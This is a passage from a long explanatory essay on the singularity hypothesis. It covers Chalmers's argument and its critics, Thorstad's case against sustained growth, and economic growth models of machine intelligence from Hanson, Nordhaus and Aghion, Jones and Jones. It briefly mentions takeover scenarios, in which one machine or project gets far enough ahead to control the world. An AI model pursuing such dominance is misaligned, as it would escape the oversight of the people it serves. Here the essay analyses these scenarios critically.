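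A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley proposed a parody that tests the thesis well. In it, a superteacher is a person taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers answered that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers, and that the limits of the brain would probably cause diminishing returns. Defenders of the original argument then have to explain why designing machines is different. They can point out that a designer can change a machine's architecture while a teacher cannot rebuild a pupil's brain, but this shows only that one particular limit is absent.

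Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he thought that if one failed to happen, the most likely reason was motivation. People might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might see no benefit in creating successors. When he discussed a possible government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they generally agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build AI+ first.

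### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* built two issues around the article. In his reply, Chalmers counted 26 contributions, written by 28 people. Nine were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. The others were a neuroscientist, a physicist, an economist, a mathematician, a psychologist, a psychiatrist, a cyberneticist, a scholar of cultural studies, two writers and a researcher from the Singularity Institute. A book on the singularity edited by Awret reprinted Chalmers's article in 2016.

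Chalmers sorted the articles by their attitude to a singularity:

| Attitude | Articles | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse it as likely | 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Lean towards it or discuss it sympathetically | 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Shulman and Bostrom, Steinhart, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
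| Wholeheartedly sceptical | 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

The groups add up to 25 because he left out Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. Six of the eight AI researchers were in the two favourable groups, in contrast to the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism". But Awret had invited many of the authors, and several, including Kurzweil and Schmidhuber, were already known for promoting such ideas, so the count is weak evidence of what either profession believed.

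Only about twelve of the articles were mainly about whether AI or a singularity would happen. The others covered topics such as consciousness, personal identity and how to prepare. For example, Shanahan (2012) began with Wittgenstein's remark about a talking lion, which he took to mean that understanding depends on a shared form of life. He then asked how much more inscrutable an AI+ would be. The question assumes that human-level AI has already produced a greater successor, so Shanahan's sympathy for the idea isn't evidence for the premises.

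Chalmers judged that three of the sceptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, engaged with his arguments in detail. He thought the three mild sceptics did so at least a little, and the remaining four hardly at all.

### Objections to the first two premises

The most effective criticism of the equivalence premise came from two sympathetic authors, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who questioned the argument from evolution. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a billion billion, its inhabitants would find that evolution had produced intelligence there, because nobody would be on the other planets to notice that it hadn't. Our own existence therefore cannot show whether intelligence evolves easily or only by extraordinary luck.

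Shulman and Bostrom discussed two ways to recover some of the evolutionary argument. One is the self-indication assumption, a rule of probability that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, and so favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. The other is evidence that intelligence evolved separately in distant lineages, such as that of the octopus. Chalmers had some sympathy with both but accepted that the doubts were serious. He gave the argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation, so the gap between emulation and the second premise matters more.

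Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers replied with what he called seat-of-the-pants estimates. He expected good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allowed another century for any remaining internal structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. These estimates make his first premise easier to defend but do little to narrow down when AI will arrive.

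Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, Francis Heylighen that it would lack embodiment, and Chris Nunn that it would lack culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could build these in by giving a machine a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems. He showed that a machine could have these things, but he didn't address how long it would take to give each new generation a body and an upbringing, which could slow the later steps considerably.

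Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation. There are problems that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve however long it runs. He placed ordinary AI in the class of systems with this limit and claimed that no system in that class can create one from a more powerful class. He concluded that AI can never lead to AI++. He also held that humans belong to the more powerful class, and that AI therefore can never even equal them.

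Chalmers's best reply is that intelligence varies enormously within a single computational class. Bringsjord's argument leaves open the possibility that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all in the same class as computers, and that this class allows intelligence well above Einstein's. And if human brains use processes that no computer can carry out, those processes exist in nature, and engineers could presumably use them in a machine. Bringsjord's objection therefore fails unless one defines intelligence by computational class, which few people do.

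Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, held that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers disagreed, because artificial evolution and machine learning can produce systems that their designers don't fully understand.

Drew McDermott, also an AI researcher, objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that the second premise needs only a small extension, from human level to slightly above it. He added that the third premise doesn't rely on extendible methods, because he expected more intelligent systems to invent new methods.

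### Objections to the third premise and the conclusion

McDermott objected mainly to the amplification premise. He called the argument unsound because the series reaches a limit if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that McDermott had missed the argument's definition, which requires each new machine to exceed its creator by at least δ.

Chalmers is right about the form of the argument, but his definition doesn't remove the difficulty. In the halving case, the second machine improves on the first by 5 points instead of 10. By his definition, it doesn't count as the next machine in the sequence, so the premise that there will always be a next machine is false in this case. McDermott had described how the premise could fail, but neither he nor Chalmers had shown whether it does.

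Chalmers also wrote that even if algorithms could not get much better, speed and numbers might bring machines close to AI++. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, a speedup of about 158 million times. This example has the same weakness as the simple speed explosion, because the project had to build reactors and separate uranium, and faster thinking would not have sped up those processes by the same factor.

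Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter. He argued that human intelligence is already growing through the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade, and through cultural development, and that these would eventually lead to AI++ without any machines. Chalmers answered that three points per decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++. He accepted that culture is more powerful, but by Hanson's own account it had taken 100,000 years to produce growth on the scale of the gap between mouse and human. Hanson's objection still shows that much of the conclusion's interest depends on when AI++ would arrive, and Chalmers defended his dates less than any other part of the argument.

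The philosopher Jesse Prinz used Bostrom's simulation argument to argue that if superintelligent beings are likely to exist, they have probably existed already and created vast numbers of simulated people, so we are probably simulated ourselves. He suggested that our creators would destroy us before we could build an AI++ that threatened them. Chalmers thought that most simulations would run unobserved, in large batches, and would pose little danger to whoever ran them. He also noted that his conclusion already allows for defeaters, and that destruction by our creators would be one. He could give the same reply to any predicted catastrophe, but each use makes his conclusion less informative about what will actually happen.

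Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about. This is a fair answer for the first two premises, which need only a ranking of systems. The proportionality thesis also needs a scale on which a 10 per cent rise means the same thing at 100 as at 10,000, and a scale based on human abilities may have no clear meaning so far above the human range.

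Dennett and McDermott also thought other subjects deserved more attention. Dennett named our dependence on the internet, and McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

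### Did nobody examine the proportionality thesis?

In his reply, Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis or on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on those questions.

The complaint is accurate if "focused" means making the thesis the main subject of an article, but it gives some commentators too little credit. McDermott's shrinking series is an objection to the thesis, however well or badly he put it. According to Awret's summary of the issue, Aleksander argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability, a point missing from Chalmers's account of him. Hutter asked whether intelligence has an upper bound, which concerns the structure of intelligence space.

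The symposium lacked evidence about how quickly returns diminish. Nobody compared successive generations of any designed system to see whether better designers had made proportionally better systems. Chalmers hadn't either, and he defended the thesis in only a few sentences. Yudkowsky took up the question in his 2013 report but left it open.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad mainly criticised the singularity hypothesis's assumptions about growth. *Against the singularity hypothesis* appeared in the refereed journal *Philosophical Studies*, online in 2024 and in print in 2025. He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, which set aside most of the objections from 2012. In the abstract of his 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published abstract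 he called them "undersupported", which is a weaker charge because an assumption can lack support and still be true. He nevertheless wrote in the published article that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a fundamental break in human history. He notes that most advocates want machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Growth of 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to raise intelligence a thousandfold. Doubling every two years would take 20 years, which he still considers too slow for what many advocates describe. The usual model is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's equations.

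Thorstad warns against projecting such curves. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This places the burden of proof on advocates, but how much evidence they need depends on how unlikely the hypothesis seemed beforehand, and his other four reasons have to establish that.

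The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, continued only because companies spent far more on research. He thinks AI would face the same decline, because the difficulty comes from the problem, whoever works on it.

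The evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong, but it doesn't show how fast the supply of research would grow. Suppose each doubling of machine intelligence takes three times as much research as the one before. If the machines work four times as fast after each doubling, successive doublings take 12 months, then 9, then less than 7. If they work only twice as fast, the doublings take 12 months, then 18, then 27. Thorstad himself notes that many models favouring a singularity already include falling research productivity, so the disagreement is over whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

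His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can become faster without limit but the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Building factories, mining materials and generating power could slow hardware progress in the same way. Research might find a different algorithm that avoids the slow part, so a bottleneck need not be permanent. But this takes time, and a fast takeoff requires machines to overcome every important bottleneck quickly.

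Thorstad's fourth reason is physical constraints. He reports that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and that chips already have trouble getting rid of heat. Chalmers had accepted that physics sets a limit somewhere and denied only that human intelligence is close to it. Limits on today's transistors do not show that it is close.

The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would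 now be about 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972.

That comparison is effective against anyone who treats chip trends as intelligence trends. The chess and Go results are less clear because both use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The other fields use different scales, so this doesn't refute the evidence from them, but it does show that Chalmers's warning about rescaling applies to his critics too.

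### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad finds only one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's article, the comparison between Turing and an average human. He objects that this evidence comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns would not diminish over many generations. He also objects that the comparison conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" doesn't help, because Turing's machines arguably couldn't design anything.

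These criticisms succeed. The Turing example gives no reason to expect proportional gains over even ten generations, let alone the 49 in the example above. But the criticisms don't refute the thesis, and Chalmers had claimed only a prima facie case for it.

Thorstad's general definition also fits Chalmers less well than it fits other advocates. Chalmers's "soon after" allows the step from AI+ to AI++ to take decades. Doubling every two years, which Thorstad finds too slow for many accounts of an explosion, would give a thousandfold increase in about 20 years. Even growth of about 10 per cent a year would give a hundredfold increase in 50 years. Chalmers's argument therefore doesn't need hyperbolic growth, but it still needs growth to continue over a very long range, and the evidence on research productivity counts against that.

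Bostrom did rely on faster growth. In *Superintelligence*, he expressed the speed of takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain a further unit of intelligence. If a machine does its own design work, its optimisation power may rise in proportion to its intelligence, I. Constant recalcitrance then gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's example of this case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

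Thorstad examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance and divides them into three groups:

- **Plausible but limited improvements.** Researchers could simplify the first brain emulation, give a machine access to a whole library, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts all of this but sees no reason to think the gains would continue for long. Humanity already has the library, he remarks.
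- **Possibilities without evidence.** A single programming insight might produce superintelligence, or machines might suddenly begin to improve quickly once they could reason well in general. Thorstad says these restate the hope behind the hypothesis.
- **A misreading of history.** Bostrom supposed that machines had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance had been falling. But the effort behind Moore's law rose about eighteenfold, and capacity is not the same as intelligence.

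The last criticism is the most damaging because it implies that Bostrom's main historical example shows the opposite of what he took it to show. If companies needed far more research to keep improving at the same rate, recalcitrance was rising. Bostrom introduced the figures with the word "suppose", so he may have meant them as an illustration, but he also described the rate as roughly in line with history and offered no better evidence for hyperbolic growth.

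Bostrom's argument that one machine could take control of the world depends partly on the machine getting far ahead before anyone can react. Thorstad also concluded that slower growth would give rivals and governments time to respond, so people who warn of catastrophe would have to explain how AI could cause one under those conditions.

### Replies to Thorstad

Defenders have mostly answered by separating a modest form of the hypothesis from an extreme one. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to recent criticism by philosophers, concedes in its abstract that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but still considers it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the abilities of AI systems in ways that matter for safety.

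*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also concedes, citing Thorstad, that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and adds that frictions in finite natural systems typically bend such growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity. But it identifies recursive self-improvement as the one factor that could significantly raise the growth rate, possibly beyond exponential growth. An S-shaped curve can also be very steep in the middle, so eventual levelling off does not determine how far machines would advance before then.

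The most direct reply is a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author. The co-author announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *rebooting the singularity* while they were still looking for a journal. In the abstract, they argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model of the conditions for rapid growth.

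A commenter on *rebooting the singularity* objected to the model's assumption that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power, so that twice the computing power does twice the research. The commenter argued that copies of one system share the same knowledge and blind spots, whereas human researchers bring different ideas and training. Asking five copies of a chatbot for research ideas may not produce ideas five times as good.

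The co-author replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. A company that could copy Ava would keep adding researchers as good as her, while one that hired other people would have to accept weaker candidates as it grew. The copies could also retrain in different subjects. The commenter accepted that a couple of extra Avas would help roughly in proportion to their number, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory".

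Both could be right about different numbers of copies. If a hundred copies do only fifty times the work of one, the supply of research grows more slowly than computing power, and ideas don't have to get much harder to find before growth slows. Researchers could test this by giving a real research project to ten copies of a system, then to a hundred, and comparing the results.

Thorstad has continued to argue that the subject receives too much attention. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview from October 2025, he argues for working on present problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism. Chalmers had answered Dennett and McDermott that a hundred people could study the singularity without neglecting anything else. That answer is less effective against Thorstad, because donors can't give the same money to two causes,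 and his article also says the hypothesis helped to draw charitable money away from global health and development.

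## Economists and the growth-explosion question

Thorstad drew much of his evidence against the singularity hypothesis from economics, including figures on the falling productivity of research. Economists had models of self-reinforcing growth by 1990, but few apart from Robin Hanson used them to examine Good's argument before 2015.

### Three kinds of rapid growth

"Explosive growth" can mean three things. An economy that used to grow at 4 per cent a year may settle at 40 per cent, which is faster growth. Growth accelerates if the rate keeps rising, even if it is finite on every date. In the most extreme case, the quantity reaches infinity by a particular date. A simple equation helps to separate them:

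dI/dt = k Iᵃ

Here I is the level of intelligence, technology or output, k sets the overall speed, and a measures how strongly the present level contributes to further gains. If a is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If a equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If a is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and from a starting level I₀ the quantity becomes infinite at

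t* = I₀^(1−a) / (k(a − 1))

The table takes I₀ = 1 and k = 0.1.

| Years | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After five years the three cases are within 15 per cent of one another, so they would be hard to tell apart from early data. Raising k brings every date forward but does not change the kind of growth. Growth that accelerates but stays finite requires something else, such as a k that rises for outside reasons. For example, with a = 1 and k doubling every decade, I reaches about 76 after 20 years and never becomes infinite.

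An intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense does not require the exponent a to be above 1, but the exponent largely determines whether "rapid" is a fair description. Reaching his mark of 100 times the human level takes 18 years in the right-hand column, 46 years with exponential growth and 180 years with a = 0.5.

### Hanson's two growth modes

Three months before the Extropians debated Vinge, Hanson (1998) asked in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. His answer depended on people investing in more capital, which for him included skills and research as well as machines. People make such investments only if the return makes up for the wait.

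Let s be the fraction of capital that goes into making more capital, and i the fraction of an investment's return that the investor keeps. The rest goes to others, for example to competitors who copy an invention. Let p be the rate at which people discount the future and n the growth rate of population. With Hanson's standard assumption about attitudes to risk, his equations give

total growth = s(p − n) / (i − s)

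He set p at 3 per cent, n at 1.4 per cent and, somewhat arbitrarily, i at 50 per cent. He estimated s at 34 per cent for 1995, which gives growth of 3.4 per cent a year. If s rose to 45 per cent, growth would be 14 per cent, and at 49 per cent it would be 78 per cent. The economy therefore has a slow mode, in which extra investment adds little, and a fast mode as s approaches i.

Hanson estimated that s had risen from 13 per cent of i in 1750 to 68 per cent in 1995. If that trend continued, the economy would reach the fast mode in about 2150. He warned that the growth figure for 1750 was very crude, and it came from only two countries.

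He doubted that any single invention could bring the fast mode sooner. To raise s, an invention would have to offer high returns even on the worst project that anyone still funds, so it would have to improve almost every kind of capital. If it improved only a few, the others would become bottlenecks. He thought even nearly free electricity generation would have only a minor effect at first, because most of what consumers pay for is transporting the electricity. A few spectacular projects wouldn't help either, since competitors would use up the extra value racing to be first.

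A machine that could replace human labour is an obvious candidate for an invention that affects everything, though Hanson did not single out intelligent machines in his paper.

### Machines as complements, then substitutes

Hanson modelled that candidate directly in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his simplest version, output depends on general technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. Ordinary computers complement people, meaning they make human work more valuable. Sufficiently intelligent machines can also substitute for people, and they get cheaper as computers do.

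At first, machine workers cost too much to be worth building, and wages rise along with output per person. Once a machine worker pays for itself, investors build as many as the economy can use. Competition then ties wages to the price of computers, and wages fall almost as fast as that price does. People could still become richer if they owned a constant share of the capital.

To see what happens to growth, suppose that labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. Technology improves by 1 per cent a year, population grows by 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 0.347 a year. Before machines replace workers, the growth rate is

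(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 per cent

Afterwards, computers take over labour's weight and human population drops out:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 per cent

The economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people kept a few jobs, with a weight of 0.05, it would double every 27 months.

In this result, the growth rate jumps to 45 per cent and stays there. Computers in the model improve no faster when machines design them than when people do. The model therefore leaves out Good's feedback, but growth still becomes ten times faster.

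Hanson deliberately left the feedback out by using an exogenous growth model, in which technology improves at a rate set outside the model. He wanted conservative estimates and did not want readers to suspect that the dramatic results came from "peculiar model features". He also tried an endogenous version, in which technology improves as people gain experience of production. In that version, lowering human labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there was no steady growth rate, and growth kept accelerating. His caution was reasonable, because nobody can measure labour's weight precisely enough to know whether an economy would grow steadily or keep accelerating.

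In the simplest version of Hanson's model, the transition is abrupt because machines become able to do every job at the same moment. Hanson therefore built another version in which people have a greater advantage in some jobs than in others. If that advantage varied threefold across the middle half of jobs and output per person grew fast enough, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. All versions assume that people can produce capital instantly and use it at once. If a chip factory took three years to build, that delay would matter in an economy that doubled every 18 months.

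### Growth eras and the 2008 article

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, extrapolated from past jumps in growth rates. He estimated that the hunting population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15, and that each transition made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. A similar transition today, he wrote, would bring a doubling time of "a week to a month". The arithmetic is a little off, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. A larger problem is that the forecast rests on two transitions, or four if one accepts the earlier ones that Hanson called very speculative.

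The cause he proposed was brain emulation, the same technology that Chalmers later relied on in his argument for AI. He gave three reasons why emulations would speed up growth:

- Factories could turn out workers far more quickly than people can raise and educate children.
- The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing.
- A larger market for computers would lead to more research on them.

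Only the third involves feedback, and none requires machines smarter than people. Hanson described the intelligence explosion as interesting but unlikely to happen soon.

None of this work appeared in an economics journal. The 1998 paper came out in the *Journal of Transhumanism* (later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*), and Hanson lists it among his non-academic publications. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* circulated as a manuscript with no journal listed, and the 2008 article was written for a magazine for engineers. Other economists seem to have written little in reply. Hanson was the only economist among the 28 commentators on Chalmers's article in 2012.

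### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Hanson at the greatest length. They debated in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and MIRI later collected the posts as a book. They agreed that machine intelligence could bring extremely fast growth. Yudkowsky thought the growth could be local, with one project improving its own machine until it was more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson expected firms to copy, buy and sell improvements, so that the whole economy would speed up and no project would get very far ahead.

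A project that starts with a millionth of the world's productive capacity must double 20 more times than the rest of the world to match it. If the project doubles every month while the world economy doubles every 15 years, this takes about 20 months. If copying and trade let the rest of the world double every month too, and the project doubles 10 per cent more often, it takes almost 17 years. Both views are therefore compatible with very fast growth, and they differ on how easily improvements spread.

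Yudkowsky argued that modest changes in brain design can have enormous effects, since human brains follow much the same plan as chimpanzee brains, yet humans came to dominate the planet. He added that a machine that redesigned itself would feed its gains back into the process that produced them, which neither evolution nor human science had done to the same extent. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died out as long as each neutron led, on average, to fewer than one other. Once Enrico Fermi's team had added enough layers of material to raise that average to 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes.

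Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on concepts nobody had tested against past episodes of growth. In the history that economists study, most progress comes from many small innovations that spread between firms. He offered the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built computer tools partly to help them build better tools. They produced the mouse and much else, but did not get far ahead of other groups.

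Engelbart's case shows that a weak feedback loop can die out. His tools helped with only part of the team's work, so his case is weak evidence about a machine that could do all of it. The comparison with chimpanzees is also incomplete, because humans became dominant through culture accumulated over many generations as well as through better brains. That favours Hanson, since culture depends on sharing. Both men gave reasons against particular premises, but neither produced a model in which readers could change a number and get the other's conclusion.

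### Sandberg's review and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*

In 2010 Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute reviewed the existing mathematical models of a technological singularity. He found many equations for accelerating growth but a notable lack of models showing how an intelligence explosion could occur. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek support this in a later review, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, noting that most of the models in Sandberg's overview do not try to spell out how AI would enter a standard economic model.

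Yudkowsky cited Sandberg's finding in his 2013 technical report for MIRI, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and identified the missing quantity as the return on cognitive reinvestment. A system can put its mental work into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the return is how much additional mental work it then has to invest. The size of this return is largely a question about the exponent a in the growth equation.

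He looked for evidence in the growth of the human brain, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, and he took this as a sign that the benefits of extra brainpower had not fallen off sharply. But competition between increasingly clever people may have raised the rewards for intelligence, in which case brains could have kept growing even with lower returns on extra brainpower.

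Yudkowsky's argument about Moore's law is more useful because one can quantify it. Chips improved exponentially while the brains of the researchers improving them stayed the same. If those researchers had been running on the chips, each improvement would have sped up the next. Suppose chip capacity grows at a rate proportional to its own value raised to the power a. With constant research effort, exponential progress means a = 1. If effort instead rises in proportion to chip capacity, a = 2, and capacity reaches infinity in finite time.

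Research effort in fact rose, as Thorstad pointed out when he criticised Bostrom for assuming it was constant. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took about an 18-fold increase in research, or roughly four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. Allowing for this lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.8. These figures would therefore still allow an explosion in chips if doubling chip capacity always doubled the research, with no waiting for factories or experiments. The historical record cannot be used to test that condition, because people did the research throughout this period.

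Yudkowsky did not settle on a value for the returns. He proposed that each side write down its return curves and state which ones were already inconsistent with history. His report, which no economics journal had reviewed, laid this out as a research plan for economists.

### Nordhaus's tests

Two years later, Nordhaus (2015), a leading growth economist, took up the subject in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. He wrote that modern macroeconomists had said remarkably little about the subject, and warned colleagues that his summary of the idea was "likely to read like science fiction". He quoted Good's paragraph without the condition that the machine be docile. Nordhaus published a refereed version in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021.

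Nordhaus's working paper helps explain why economists were silent for so long. In the 1980s they had built models with unlimited growth rates, notably Paul Romer's models of technological change. Economists who worked with data did not take this possibility seriously, because productivity growth was not speeding up and the models lacked diminishing returns to research. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and economist, had come close to the question in 1965, the year of Good's paper. He believed that computers would be able to do anything a person could do, yet expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus thought that if Simon was right about computers, he was probably wrong about productivity. Nordhaus's history of the subject in economics goes from Keynes through Simon to Romer and does not mention Hanson.

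Growth in Nordhaus's own model depends on how easily information can replace other things, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever is getting cheaper, so rapidly improving computers gradually become most of the economy and overall growth speeds up. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and better computers eventually stop adding much to growth because everything else holds the economy back.

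Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed amount of labour, and capital that improved by 10 per cent a year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soared, even though workers' share of income shrank towards zero. Wages fall in Hanson's simple model because machines replace workers one for one. In Nordhaus's model, machines are an imperfect substitute for workers, so adding more machines still makes each worker more productive.

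Nordhaus then compared the predictions with American data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that are getting cheaper | A slight shift the other way, lowering consumption growth by about 0.1 points a year at most | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | A slight decline from an average of 1.3% a year since 1949 | Negative |
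| Capital takes a rising share of income | A rise of almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Declines of 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital rises rapidly relative to output | A slow fall | Negative |
| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | A rise in software and research, but a fall in computers since 1990 | Positive |
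| Wage growth accelerates | 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

He also extended the two positive trends into the future. Capital's share of income would reach 80 per cent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. In his simulation, growth passed 20 per cent a year at that share. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

These are empirical tests, the highest level on the scale of engagement, but they test a different hypothesis from Good's. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observed that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. No machine in the model designs a better one, and growth stays finite on every date. The tests were well suited to detecting a gradual takeover by information capital, and they found little sign of one. They could not detect a feedback loop that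 begins only when machines become good enough at research, because data from before that point would look normal whether or not such a loop was coming.

### Bottlenecks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) put machine research into a standard growth model. It distinguished a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but are finite on any date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. It cited Solomonoff and a 2013 report by Yudkowsky as examples of earlier analysis of the second type, so work from outside the universities had reached mainstream economics within four years.

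If machines do all the research, the growth equation can describe how new ideas depend on the stock of ideas, with a = 1 + φ, where φ measures how much existing ideas help people or machines find new ones. Any φ above zero produces a Type II explosion. Aghion and colleagues also showed that an explosion may not require full automation. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, output can become infinite once machines do a large enough share of the tasks. If it is below 1, machines have to do every task, because any tasks left to people limit output. Jones later marked one step in the published proof as wrong and credited Trammell with a correct one.

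They then set out four obstacles:

- **Tasks that machines cannot do.** If some essential task still needs people, and nothing else can easily replace it, the number of people limits growth.
- **Harder searches.** If φ is negative, each new idea makes the next harder to find. A better researcher is like a better fisherman, they wrote, but "it would not change what is in the pond". Thorstad later used the same image.
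- **Essential work that improves slowly.** Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved modestly and face limits set by thermodynamics.
- **Weaker incentives.** If part of research still needs people, and new inventions replace old ones almost at once, nobody can profit from doing that part.

The third obstacle can bind even after an intelligence explosion. Let c be productivity in mental tasks and p productivity in physical ones, and suppose that output is

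Y = 2 / (1/c + 1/p)

With c = p = 1, output is 1. Making c ten times larger raises output to 1.8, and making it infinite raises output only to 2. Aghion and colleagues noted that a superintelligent machine might discover how to do physical work far more productively, which would raise p and therefore the limit on output. Whether this is possible depends on how close physical processes are to limits that no discovery can remove.

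The distinction between intelligence and output matters for Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute. A project could have a machine far more intelligent than any person and still not outproduce the rest of the world, because the project would need the same mines and power stations as everyone else.

### Measuring the feedback

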